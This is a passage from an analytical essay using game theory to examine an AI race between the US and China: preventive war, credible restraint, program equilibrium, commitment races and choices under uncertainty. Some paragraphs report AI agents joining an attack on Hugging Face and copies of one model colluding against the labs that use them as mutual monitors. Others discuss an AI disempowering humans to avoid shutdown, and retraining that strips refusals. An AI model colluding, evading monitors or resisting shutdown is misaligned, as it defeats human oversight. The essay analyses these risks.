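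Root finds that repetition makes cooperation harder, though it usually helps. The wonder weapon may help to explain why. When such a weapon is possible, states cooperate only if they value the next round at least 86% as much as the current one. Even a perfectly patient state will therefore sabotage its rival if the chance that a breakthrough ends the contest is more than about 14% each round. Each extra round also adds another chance of a breakthrough.

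A preemptive strike can remove the punishment. If the victim can't retaliate, the attacker gets 9 in every round instead of 3, and no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. A secure nuclear arsenal prevents this because the victim can still retaliate.

In the last row, every outcome except mutual cooperation is 6.5 lower, to represent the shared danger. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. But a state that expects sabotage still does better to sabotage too, because −4.5 is better than −10.5. The game has become a stag hunt, and the two states still need a reason to trust each other. Small risks can add up to a danger of this size, since a 5% chance of catastrophe in each round becomes 40% over ten rounds.

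### Making an attack less useful

States could also try to prevent war by protecting themselves. Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure, improve its intelligence about Chinese progress and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. It would also prepare power grids, hospitals and other essential services to survive AI-assisted attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster whatever path AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

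Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, no single step would give either side total dominance, and neither would have much reason for a desperate attack. His strategy is most convincing in that case. It would be less convincing if software improved so quickly that one side pulled far ahead within months.

The preventive-war model suggests that the effect of resilience depends on who gains it and when. Suppose the declining state protects its arsenal and infrastructure well enough that its chance of winning a later war will fall only to 0.45, not 0.1. It then no longer needs to attack, however far ahead its rival is in AI. The leading state might therefore be safer if its rival's nuclear forces were secure.

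Fortifying the leader's data centres is riskier. Suppose the chance of winning stands for the chance that an attack wrecks the leader's programme, and fortifications will cut it from 0.5 to 0.2 in the next period. The best peace is then worth 1.9 to the declining state and attacking now is worth 4, so the building work gives it a reason to attack. Once the fortifications are finished, an attack is worth only 1, no better than the best peace even if the chance is about to fall to 0.1. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning against fortification therefore makes sense during a crisis, while Mazarr's advice makes sense well before one.

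Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he doubts the two countries trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

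## Could bargains or binding commitments hold as power shifts?

The commitment problem behind preventive war also makes peaceful bargains hard to strike. If the United States expected to reach superintelligence first, it could promise never to use it to threaten China's existence as a state, but China would have reason to doubt that the United States would keep that promise after such a large shift in power.

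### Promises from a future winner

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways to make such a promise believable. They use "trampling" to mean threatening a rival's survival, and "restraint" to mean that the United States would not do this even if AI made it easy. They doubt that AI will make trampling possible, but a rival might start a war merely because it feared being trampled, so restraint would serve American interests too.

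They identify two difficulties. First, power shifts, so a penalty that would hurt the United States today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and power may alter the aims of those already there.

A government can try to show good intentions by accepting a cost, and the timing of the cost matters.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive government? |
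|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | Only if its reputation is worth more than domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey limits | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A permanent budget for the same work | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party (escrow) | Only if the assets are worth more than domination |

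Suppose domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive government. It would spend 10 now to look peaceful, since it could still gain the 50 later, so a rival would learn nothing from the spending. A deposit of 60 that it would forfeit by attacking should deter it. But if AI made the country ten times richer, losing that deposit might hurt only as much as losing 6 does today.

Patell and Guest still count reducible costs among the more promising signals, because they don't depend on voters or allies to punish a broken promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to seize the chips and strike its rival at the same time, which is harder than doing either alone. Patell and Guest think the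 United States would be very unlikely to agree to this today.

The measures available sooner are weaker. Diplomats can renew private assurances to a rival whenever American leaders or their aims change, but such assurances are easy to give insincerely. They can also negotiate commitments that require greater sacrifices. The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents developers use to guide an AI's behavior. If every American AI then refused to help violate that sovereignty, the promise would be self-enforcing. However, developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and each model would have to pass the refusal on to any successor it helped to build. A method for fixing an AI's goals that firmly could also lock in bad ones.

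Limits built into chips might prevent AI from having the most threatening abilities, but the technology could take several years to develop. An AI without those abilities could still do research that led to new weapons.

Institutions could help by making an attack harder to order. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. The wording would matter a great deal, since one earlier bill covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner. Current exceptions also let a president keep a covert operation secret from most of Congress indefinitely. New rules for AI-derived weapons might even alarm a rival, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

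None of these measures would be enough alone, though several together might be. Patell and Guest find that restraint is hardest to make credible when a rival is certain that the United States alone will gain the new capabilities. Making it credible would then take a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. This becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would last.

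The preventive-war example shows roughly how much uncertainty about the rival's future power can help keep the peace. Fighting now was worth 4 to the declining state. Suppose peace gives it the whole prize this period and half of it in every later period, which is worth 5.5. If the stronger state tramples it after the first period, it gets only 1. The declining state then keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of being trampled is at most one in three. If it is certain that its rival will be able to trample it, it has to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival would hold back. If it sees only an even chance that the rival will be able to, it has to be only one-third sure.

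### Why the side behind would refuse a freeze

An agreement to slow down would postpone the shift in power, but if both countries stop where they are, the leader keeps its lead. In an illustrative case, coming first is worth 10, coming second 2 and catastrophe −10. If the race continues, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the follower has a 40% chance of coming first if catastrophe is avoided. A slowdown that preserves the lead cuts the risk to 5%, but the follower is then certain to come second if catastrophe is avoided.

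| | Value to the follower | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The race continues | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| A slowdown preserves the lead | 1.4 | 9 |
| The race continues, but the leader has cut the follower's chance to 10% | 0.2 | 5.4 |

The follower refuses the slowdown, even though slowing down would be much safer, because it would give up its chance of winning. China may well see its position this way. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

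*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the same difficulty. They argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual slowdown. The obvious target is China's access to advanced chips. In the example, the threat works if it would push the follower's chance of winning below about 28%, because the slowdown is then the follower's better option. The threat is also credible, since the leader would gain from throttling even if talks failed.

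Retaliation could change that. In the example, throttling is worth about 1.9 to the leader, so the threat to throttle would not be credible if retaliation reduced the leader's payoff by more than that. On 16 November 2026, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China had only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, with the suspension due to expire later that month.

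China may also be less dependent on American chips than the threat requires. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence. He attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, throttling would still hurt China. But if China accepted an agreement only because of the threat, it would want to leave once its own chips raised the follower's chance in a race back above 28%.

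The United States would also have to convince China that it would stop throttling in return for a slowdown. That could be difficult because, The Straits Times reports, officials in Beijing see the latest restrictions as a product of divisions within the Trump administration. Carrying out the threat suddenly would itself shift power sharply, which could tempt China to attack.

A leader could instead make second place more attractive. In the example, the follower accepts the slowdown if second place is worth at least 2.8. If the leader promises 4, the follower accepts when it is at least 40% sure the leader will keep its promise. A threat and a promise together could therefore succeed where neither would alone. Only the promise gives the follower a reason to keep the deal when the threat weakens, but it is also harder than the threat for a future winner to make credible.

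### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI dialogue of the year in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a summit that ended on 25 September.

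The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange in November. It also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi emphasised that AI must stay under human control.

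China confirmed the dialogue, the channel and the November date as part of an eight-point consensus. Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording of the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Neither government announced a limit on how fast it would develop AI. McGuire thought these modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

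Even the modest part, the incident channel, was still not operating by mid-November, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. OpenAI's delays in disclosing what its agents had done suggest that the first step would take real effort.

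Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement, and neither government explained how anyone would check compliance.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the expert exchange promised in September. UDN reports that both sides confirmed the exchange for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether it took place. If it did, the two countries would still have a way to negotiate something stronger. However, either country could abandon anything the two have announced without losing much.

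### Programs that read each other

In principle, a program's code can show in advance what the program will do, whereas nobody can look inside a government to see whether it will keep its word. In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz imagined players who submit programs to act for them. Each program reads the other's code before choosing a move.

The simplest useful program for a prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If both players submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1.

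Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and no court can enforce a deal. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes this way, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. A player that will soon be stronger can also bind itself, provided it can't replace its program afterwards.

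Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so the players still have to find the better equilibrium. And the copy test is brittle. If two governments wrote the same rule but one version had an extra space, both programs would defect.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program in "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019). It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 levels on average. Every level above then copies that cooperation. A program that always defected would earn only about 1.2 against it. The two programs need not be identical, but each must be able to run the other.

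Real AI systems are much harder to inspect than a one-line rule. A modern model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, set by training, and even its makers can't reliably predict its behavior from them. A laboratory that gave a rival its weights to inspect would also be giving away the model. Patell and Guest add that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo a model's training to refuse requests, so the model that passed inspection might not be the one in use a week later. The rival would also have to be sure that the laboratory had no second, secret system.

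Even a perfectly transparent AI binds a government only if the government can't overrule it. Tennenholtz's idea would probably be easier to apply to something small, such as the software that controls access to chips held in escrow. Inspectors could read a short program that locked the chips under agreed conditions. They would still need to trust the information the program used to determine whether those conditions had been met.

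### Hurrying to make threats

The power to bind yourself can also make bargaining more dangerous. In a 2019 essay, "The Commitment Races Problem", Daniel Kokotajlo argued that players who can make binding commitments may rush to make them first. They would then have little time to think and could lock themselves into incompatible threats.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. In this version, states A and B disagree over whose rules will govern superintelligence, and A's payoff is listed first.

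| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A binds itself to stand firm and B learns of it in time, B's best reply is to give way, because B then gets 1 instead of −10. A gets 4, compared with only 1 if B had bound itself first.

Suppose both states hurry, and there is a 10% chance that each binds itself before learning what the other has done. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, and the slower state gives way. Hurrying is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.25 to each. That is less than the 2 each would get if both gave way, but more than the 1 a state gets by waiting while its rival hurries. Each state therefore does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and accept a 10% chance of disaster.

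If the chance of a clash is above 12%, a state that expects its rival to hurry to commit should wait. The race to commit then itself becomes a game of chicken. Better communication could lower the chance of a clash, but it could also tempt the states to hurry again.

One reply to Kokotajlo is that B can refuse to give in to anyone who makes a commitment in order to exploit it. If A knows this, A gains nothing by trying. But B's refusal is also a commitment, so if A committed first or doesn't believe B, neither yields and they crash. They also need to agree on what counts as exploitation, since each could sincerely regard its own demand as fair and the other's as a threat.

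Conditional commitments are safer. A could bind itself to accept an even split with any rival that has made the same commitment, and to stand firm against all others. This is close to Tennenholtz's program, and it prevents a clash if both states read each other's commitments before fixing their demands. But a state that expects its rival to adapt may gain by committing first and refusing to read its rival's commitment.

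Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggest limiting the damage when bargaining fails. In their work on "safe Pareto improvements", the players instruct their representatives to bargain as they otherwise would, but agree beforehand to replace the worst outcome with a milder one. If each side lost 3 in a clash instead of 10, both would be better off whenever they clashed. It is hard to keep the representatives as cautious as before, because a milder clash would tempt both to stand firm more often.

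Fortunately, governments are bad at making commitments they can't reverse, because their leaders change and they can usually find a way out of a threat. Companies are no better, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. Commitment races are therefore more dangerous if governments hand decisions to AI systems whose instructions they can't change quickly, especially if those systems bargain faster than people can follow.

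### When AI systems are players themselves

An AI with goals of its own would face the same commitment problem with the people who built it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein describe the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, and the AI can try to disempower them first. A human promise not to switch the AI off isn't credible, because humans could break it whenever that suited them.

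They propose giving such AIs the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then gain from trading repeatedly, which would give both something to lose by fighting. Suppose attacking first is worth 20 in total to either side, and each side values every period at 0.9 times the one before. Peace without trade is worth 1 per period, or 10 in total, so attacking is better. If trade raises the value of peace to 3 per period, the total is 30, and a side that expects the other to keep the peace will do the same.

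However, this may not last through an abrupt transition, because trade keeps the peace only while each side needs what the other offers. An AI that could soon run its own factories and laboratories might gain little from human work. If the value of peace fell back to 1 per period in the example, the AI would do better to attack. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but this doesn't stop the stronger party from taking the other's land and energy if those are worth more than the trade.

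Property rights could also hasten the shift in power by letting AIs accumulate wealth legally. And it isn't obvious who would hold the rights, since a developer could copy an AI many times or retrain it until it no longer wanted what it had bargained for. The proposal is most plausible for AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but still depend on them. It would gain less time if AI passed through that stage within weeks.

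The proposal also assumes that the AI can see the value of a lasting arrangement. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that present methods prepare AI poorly for this. Developers train and test AI on data, measures of success and benchmarks that don't change in response to it. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to what it does. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern in their behaviour, the sooner they change that behaviour.

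Trivedi and colleagues invent a scenario in which AI booking agents make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Every system does its job well, yet fully booked restaurants have empty tables. Such situations usually have several equilibria, some much worse than others, and an AI that treats everyone else as a fixed part of its environment has no reason to help reach a good one. Trivedi and colleagues think greater intelligence could make this worse, because a more capable AI exploits opportunities faster and provokes stronger reactions. They want developers to train and test AI alongside other agents that adapt to it.

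Their argument is conceptual, and its conclusion depends partly on their definition of cooperation as the process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In a narrower sense, AIs can already learn to cooperate without anyone intending it. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learn, without communicating, to keep prices high together at their customers' expense. In July 2026, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These cases suggest that AIs may find it easier to cooperate with each other than with the people their actions affect. If copies of one model can coordinate in this way, a laboratory that relies on them to watch each other may have less protection than it thinks.

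## How do players choose when they do not know the odds?

Most of the examples so far give the catastrophe probability q a definite value, but real governments and laboratories have no such figure. The 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* draws on surveys whose estimates run from about 5% for human extinction to 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome. These estimates cover different outcomes, but a player still has to choose, and the best choice changes depending on whether q is 5% or 31%.

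### How sure of its rival a player has to be

In the LessWrong game, winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and a mutual pause 0. At a q of 15%, above the 10% where the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, mutual pausing is an equilibrium. A player whose rival pauses gets 0 by pausing and −0.5 by racing. If the rival races, racing yields −1.35 and pausing −2.2. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. The average payoffs are

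Pause: −2.2 × (1 − p)

Race: −0.5 × p − 1.35 × (1 − p)

Pausing is better if 1.35p > 0.85, so the player should pause only if it is more than 63% sure that its rival will. For any q, the condition is

p > (1 − q) / 9q

| q | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Pausing is never better |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18.2% | 50% |
| 31% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% |

In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to pause or race. At those odds, pausing is worth (−1 − 8q)/2 and racing is worth (1 − 19q)/2, so pausing is better if 11q > 2, or q is above about 18%. If q is between 10% and 18%, neither side would break a pause it was sure the other would keep, but a player with no idea what its rival will do should race.

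If the loser lost 5 instead of 1, the 10% threshold would stay the same, but pausing would be risk-dominant only above 31%. The range in which restraint is possible but fragile would then be more than twice as wide.

Extra rivals also make restraint harder. Suppose a player has five rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil the pause. For the player to be 63% sure that all five will pause, each must be about 91% likely to do so.

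### How small doubts can spread

Risk dominance can decide the outcome even when rational players can see that a mutual pause is better for both. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied global games, in which each player has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. They proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players have to follow the risk-dominant strategy as the errors shrink towards zero.

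Suppose two governments estimate q privately, with no other information, and each estimate can be off by up to one percentage point in either direction. A government whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects of its rival. If all errors are equally likely, a government whose estimate is 10.5% faces about a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%. It can therefore be at most 72% sure that the rival will pause, and it needs to be about 95% sure before it will pause too, so it races. A government whose estimate is 11% can work this out, so it has the same worry that a rival at 10.5% will race.

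The chain ends at about 18%, where a government will pause even if it thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own. Smaller errors add more steps to the chain but hardly change where it ends. Two governments that both estimate 15% would therefore race, even though each knows the other's estimate is at least 13%.

The full theorem requires an extreme at each end of the range, where one action is best whatever the other player does. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example in which two players decide whether to invest. When conditions are good enough, investing is profitable whatever the other player does, and when they are bad enough, it is never profitable. The AI race has only one of these extremes, because racing is the best reply to racing at any q below 100%. The chain of reasoning therefore rules out restraint below 18%, but no similar chain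 rules out racing above 18%, and racing at every estimate remains an equilibrium. That would change if competition itself made catastrophe much more likely, because a worried enough government would then pause even if its rival raced, and a second chain could start from the highest estimates.

Good public information can break the chain. If both governments have read the same scientific assessment, and each knows that the other has, they have less reason to fear that the other sees a lower risk. Morris and Shin find that there can again be several equilibria when public information is precise enough compared with private information. In their example, if the typical error of the public estimate is a tenth of the range where both outcomes are possible, the outcome is certain to be unique only when private errors are at most about a third as large as the public error. A joint assessment that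 put q at 15% could therefore make a mutual pause possible again, but would not guarantee it.

It is unclear how far this theory applies to an AI race. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007), a paper by proponents of the theory, lists the objection that nobody knows what the "noisy signals" are in real life, which makes it hard to argue about their precision. The laboratory evidence is mixed. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support as strong, but in the experiment in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half of the participants chose the strategy leading to the equilibrium that was both risk-dominant and better for everyone.

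### Choosing without probabilities

Even the governments in a global game have a usable estimate of q. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. A drug regulator can count how many patients suffer liver damage at a given dose, but there are no comparable data on superintelligence. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that such uncertainty is real and may affect decisions about AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI poses an even harder problem, because people cannot conceive of all the relevant events.

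Suppose a government believes only that q lies somewhere between 0 and 50%, and it does not know what its rival will do. These are its payoffs at the extremes:

| | Rival pauses, q = 0 | Rival pauses, q = 50% | Rival races, q = 0 | Rival races, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4.5 |
| **Pause** | 0 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

Neither row is better in every column, so the government needs a rule for weighing the columns against each other. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses two rules that need no probabilities. One is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied and which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −4.5 for racing and −5 for pausing, so a government that follows maximin races.

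A player's regret is how much it loses by not having made the best choice for the situation it turns out to be in. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A government that races when its rival pauses and q is 50% gets −4 when it could have had 0, a regret of 4. A government that pauses never has a regret above 1, so under this rule it pauses. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

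Maximin judges each option only by its worst case, which is tempting when that case is a catastrophe. In this game, it favours racing whenever the upper limit on q is below 100%, which is strange advice from a rule that is supposed to be cautious. The worst case always includes a racing rival, and a player that pauses against a racer faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning. Maximin gives no weight to the chance that both players pause and avoid the danger altogether. A defender could answer that a government does not control its rival and has a duty to prepare for the worst. But the advice to race depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If the risk could be as high as 50% with one racer and more than about 56% with two, maximin would favour pausing.

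Minimax regret gives weight to missed opportunities as well as disasters, but it ignores how likely each situation is. A regret of 4 counts in full even if the rival will almost certainly race. The result also depends on the assumed range of q. If q could not exceed 20%, the rule would no longer favour pausing. Even with the original range, it would favour racing if the harm from losing were greater than 7.

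Critics also object that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose q can be at most 25%. The largest regret is then 1.5 for racing and 1 for pausing, so the government pauses. Now suppose it could also sabotage its rival. Sabotage would let it race alone if the rival was racing, but would start a war, with a loss of 10, if the rival was pausing. The government would reject sabotage because of the possible war. But the largest regret for pausing rises to 2, because sabotage would have won the race if q was 0 and the rival was racing. The largest regret for racing is still 1.5, so the government now races. A defender of the rule can reply that a missed chance to win is a real loss, but it is odd for a rejected option to affect the choice between the other two.

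The standard alternative is to maximise expected utility by weighting each outcome by its probability. In this game only the average of q matters, as long as the rival's choice does not depend on q. If every value from 0 to 50% is equally likely, the average is 25%, and a government should pause if it is more than a third sure that its rival will pause. If low values seem more likely and the average is 12%, it has to be 81% sure. Two advisers with the same evidence could defend different averages, and neither could prove the other wrong.

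Supporters of expected utility reply, reasonably, that nobody can avoid judging what is likely. A government that sets the upper limit at 50% has already decided that 60% is too unlikely to matter. It can at least work out how sure of its rival it would have to be at each plausible q, and see whether its choice changes. Here the choice does change, so a government cannot escape its uncertainty about q or about its rival by picking a different decision rule.

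The two governments may also follow different rules. If both minimise regret, both pause. But if one follows maximin, it races, and the other gets between −1 and −5 for pausing. A government that knew its rival followed maximin would do better to race as well.

### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Players who instead try to reduce their uncertainty about each other can increase the danger, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in their model has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A higher µ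 makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When e is 1 and µ is 2, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take big risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 20%, however capable it is, because if it were more cautious, its rival could profitably overtake it. Close races between two strong teams are far more common than races between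 two very weak ones, so public knowledge is more dangerous at these values of e and µ. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning, and it measures how decisive each race is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 2, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. In the main simulation, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6.

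If two states in a decisive race discover they are level, they have a strong reason to cut corners, because a slight edge would probably win. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains them little, so they quickly become more careful. Public knowledge then helps mainly by showing some laggards that they are too far behind to catch up. As in the earlier model, states that do not know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

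Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable public information might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, publicly demonstrated a small Soviet lead and pushed the United States to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

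Publishing capabilities is most likely to backfire in an abrupt transition, because a lead of a few weeks might bring permanent dominance, which would make the race highly decisive. Beliefs can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the race became more secretive and less careful. Confident talk about imminent superintelligence could therefore have a similar effect, even if it was wrong.

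The risk also depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the laggard. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a larger known gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Bitter rivals may therefore gain little from learning that they are far apart.

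Better knowledge of the danger can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose both governments in the LessWrong game think q is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. The average is 15%, so they can sustain a mutual pause worth 0. A public study then reveals the true value. If q is 25%, they can keep pausing, but if it is 5%, both race and get −0.45. On average, the study leaves each of them 0.225 worse off. If they had been racing before the study, at −1.35 each, the study would have helped them, provided that a finding of 25% persuaded both to stop.

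### Why transparency helps in other models

Openness usually helps in the earlier models by Fudenberg and Koh, where rivals can stop or slow down together, because firms move repeatedly and can respond to what they see. In the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, states choose a safety level only once. News about a rival's strength can change that choice, but states have no later move in which to reward restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would play a different role in a race that unfolds over time and allows agreements.

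The models also differ in what rivals can see. Under a pacing agreement, rivals need to know about each other's conduct, such as whether a forbidden training run has begun, but they may not need to know how capable each other's best unreleased model is. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use internally, but warns that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before release. Inspectors could reduce this problem by telling rivals only whether a company had kept to the agreement.

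Voluntary disclosure would be less reliable, because silence is also informative. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker who does not know which makes a minor attack, and the defender loses 2. An attacker who knows the defender is strong does not attack, while one who knows the defender is weak makes a major attack, and the defender loses 10. The AI will reveal strength whenever it can, so the attacker takes silence as proof of weakness. If strength and weakness are equally likely, the defender's average loss rises from 2 to 5.

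The defender would be better off if the AI could commit to revealing no useful information. Rivals in an AI race have a similar reason to agree in advance on what inspectors will report, when neither knows which side the findings will favour.

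## Would real players find an equilibrium in time?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how players would reach one, and an abrupt transition may give them only one attempt.

### What Nash's theorem guarantees

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only when there are finitely many players and options and players may randomise. Without those conditions, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever number one player names, the other could win by naming a larger one. Randomising doesn't help, because against any random rule a player can find a number large enough to win 99% of the time, and both players can't win that often. But if the rules cap the numbers at 100, both players naming 100 is an equilibrium. Two laboratories trying to outspend each other would be in the game without a cap if money were unlimited.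 Real budgets have limits, so the main danger is probably not that no equilibrium exists.

### An inspection game

Some games have an equilibrium only if players randomise. Suppose a developer has agreed to hold back. Each month it chooses whether to comply or cheat, and a monitor chooses whether to inspect. Inspections always detect cheating. The developer gets 0 if it complies, 2 if it cheats undetected and −8 if it is caught. The monitor loses 1 if it inspects and 10 if it misses cheating.

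| | Monitor inspects | Monitor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer cheats** | −8, −1 | 2, −10 |

In every cell, one side would want to change its choice. If the monitor never inspects, the developer cheats. The monitor then starts inspecting and the developer complies, so the monitor stops inspecting to save money, and the developer cheats again.

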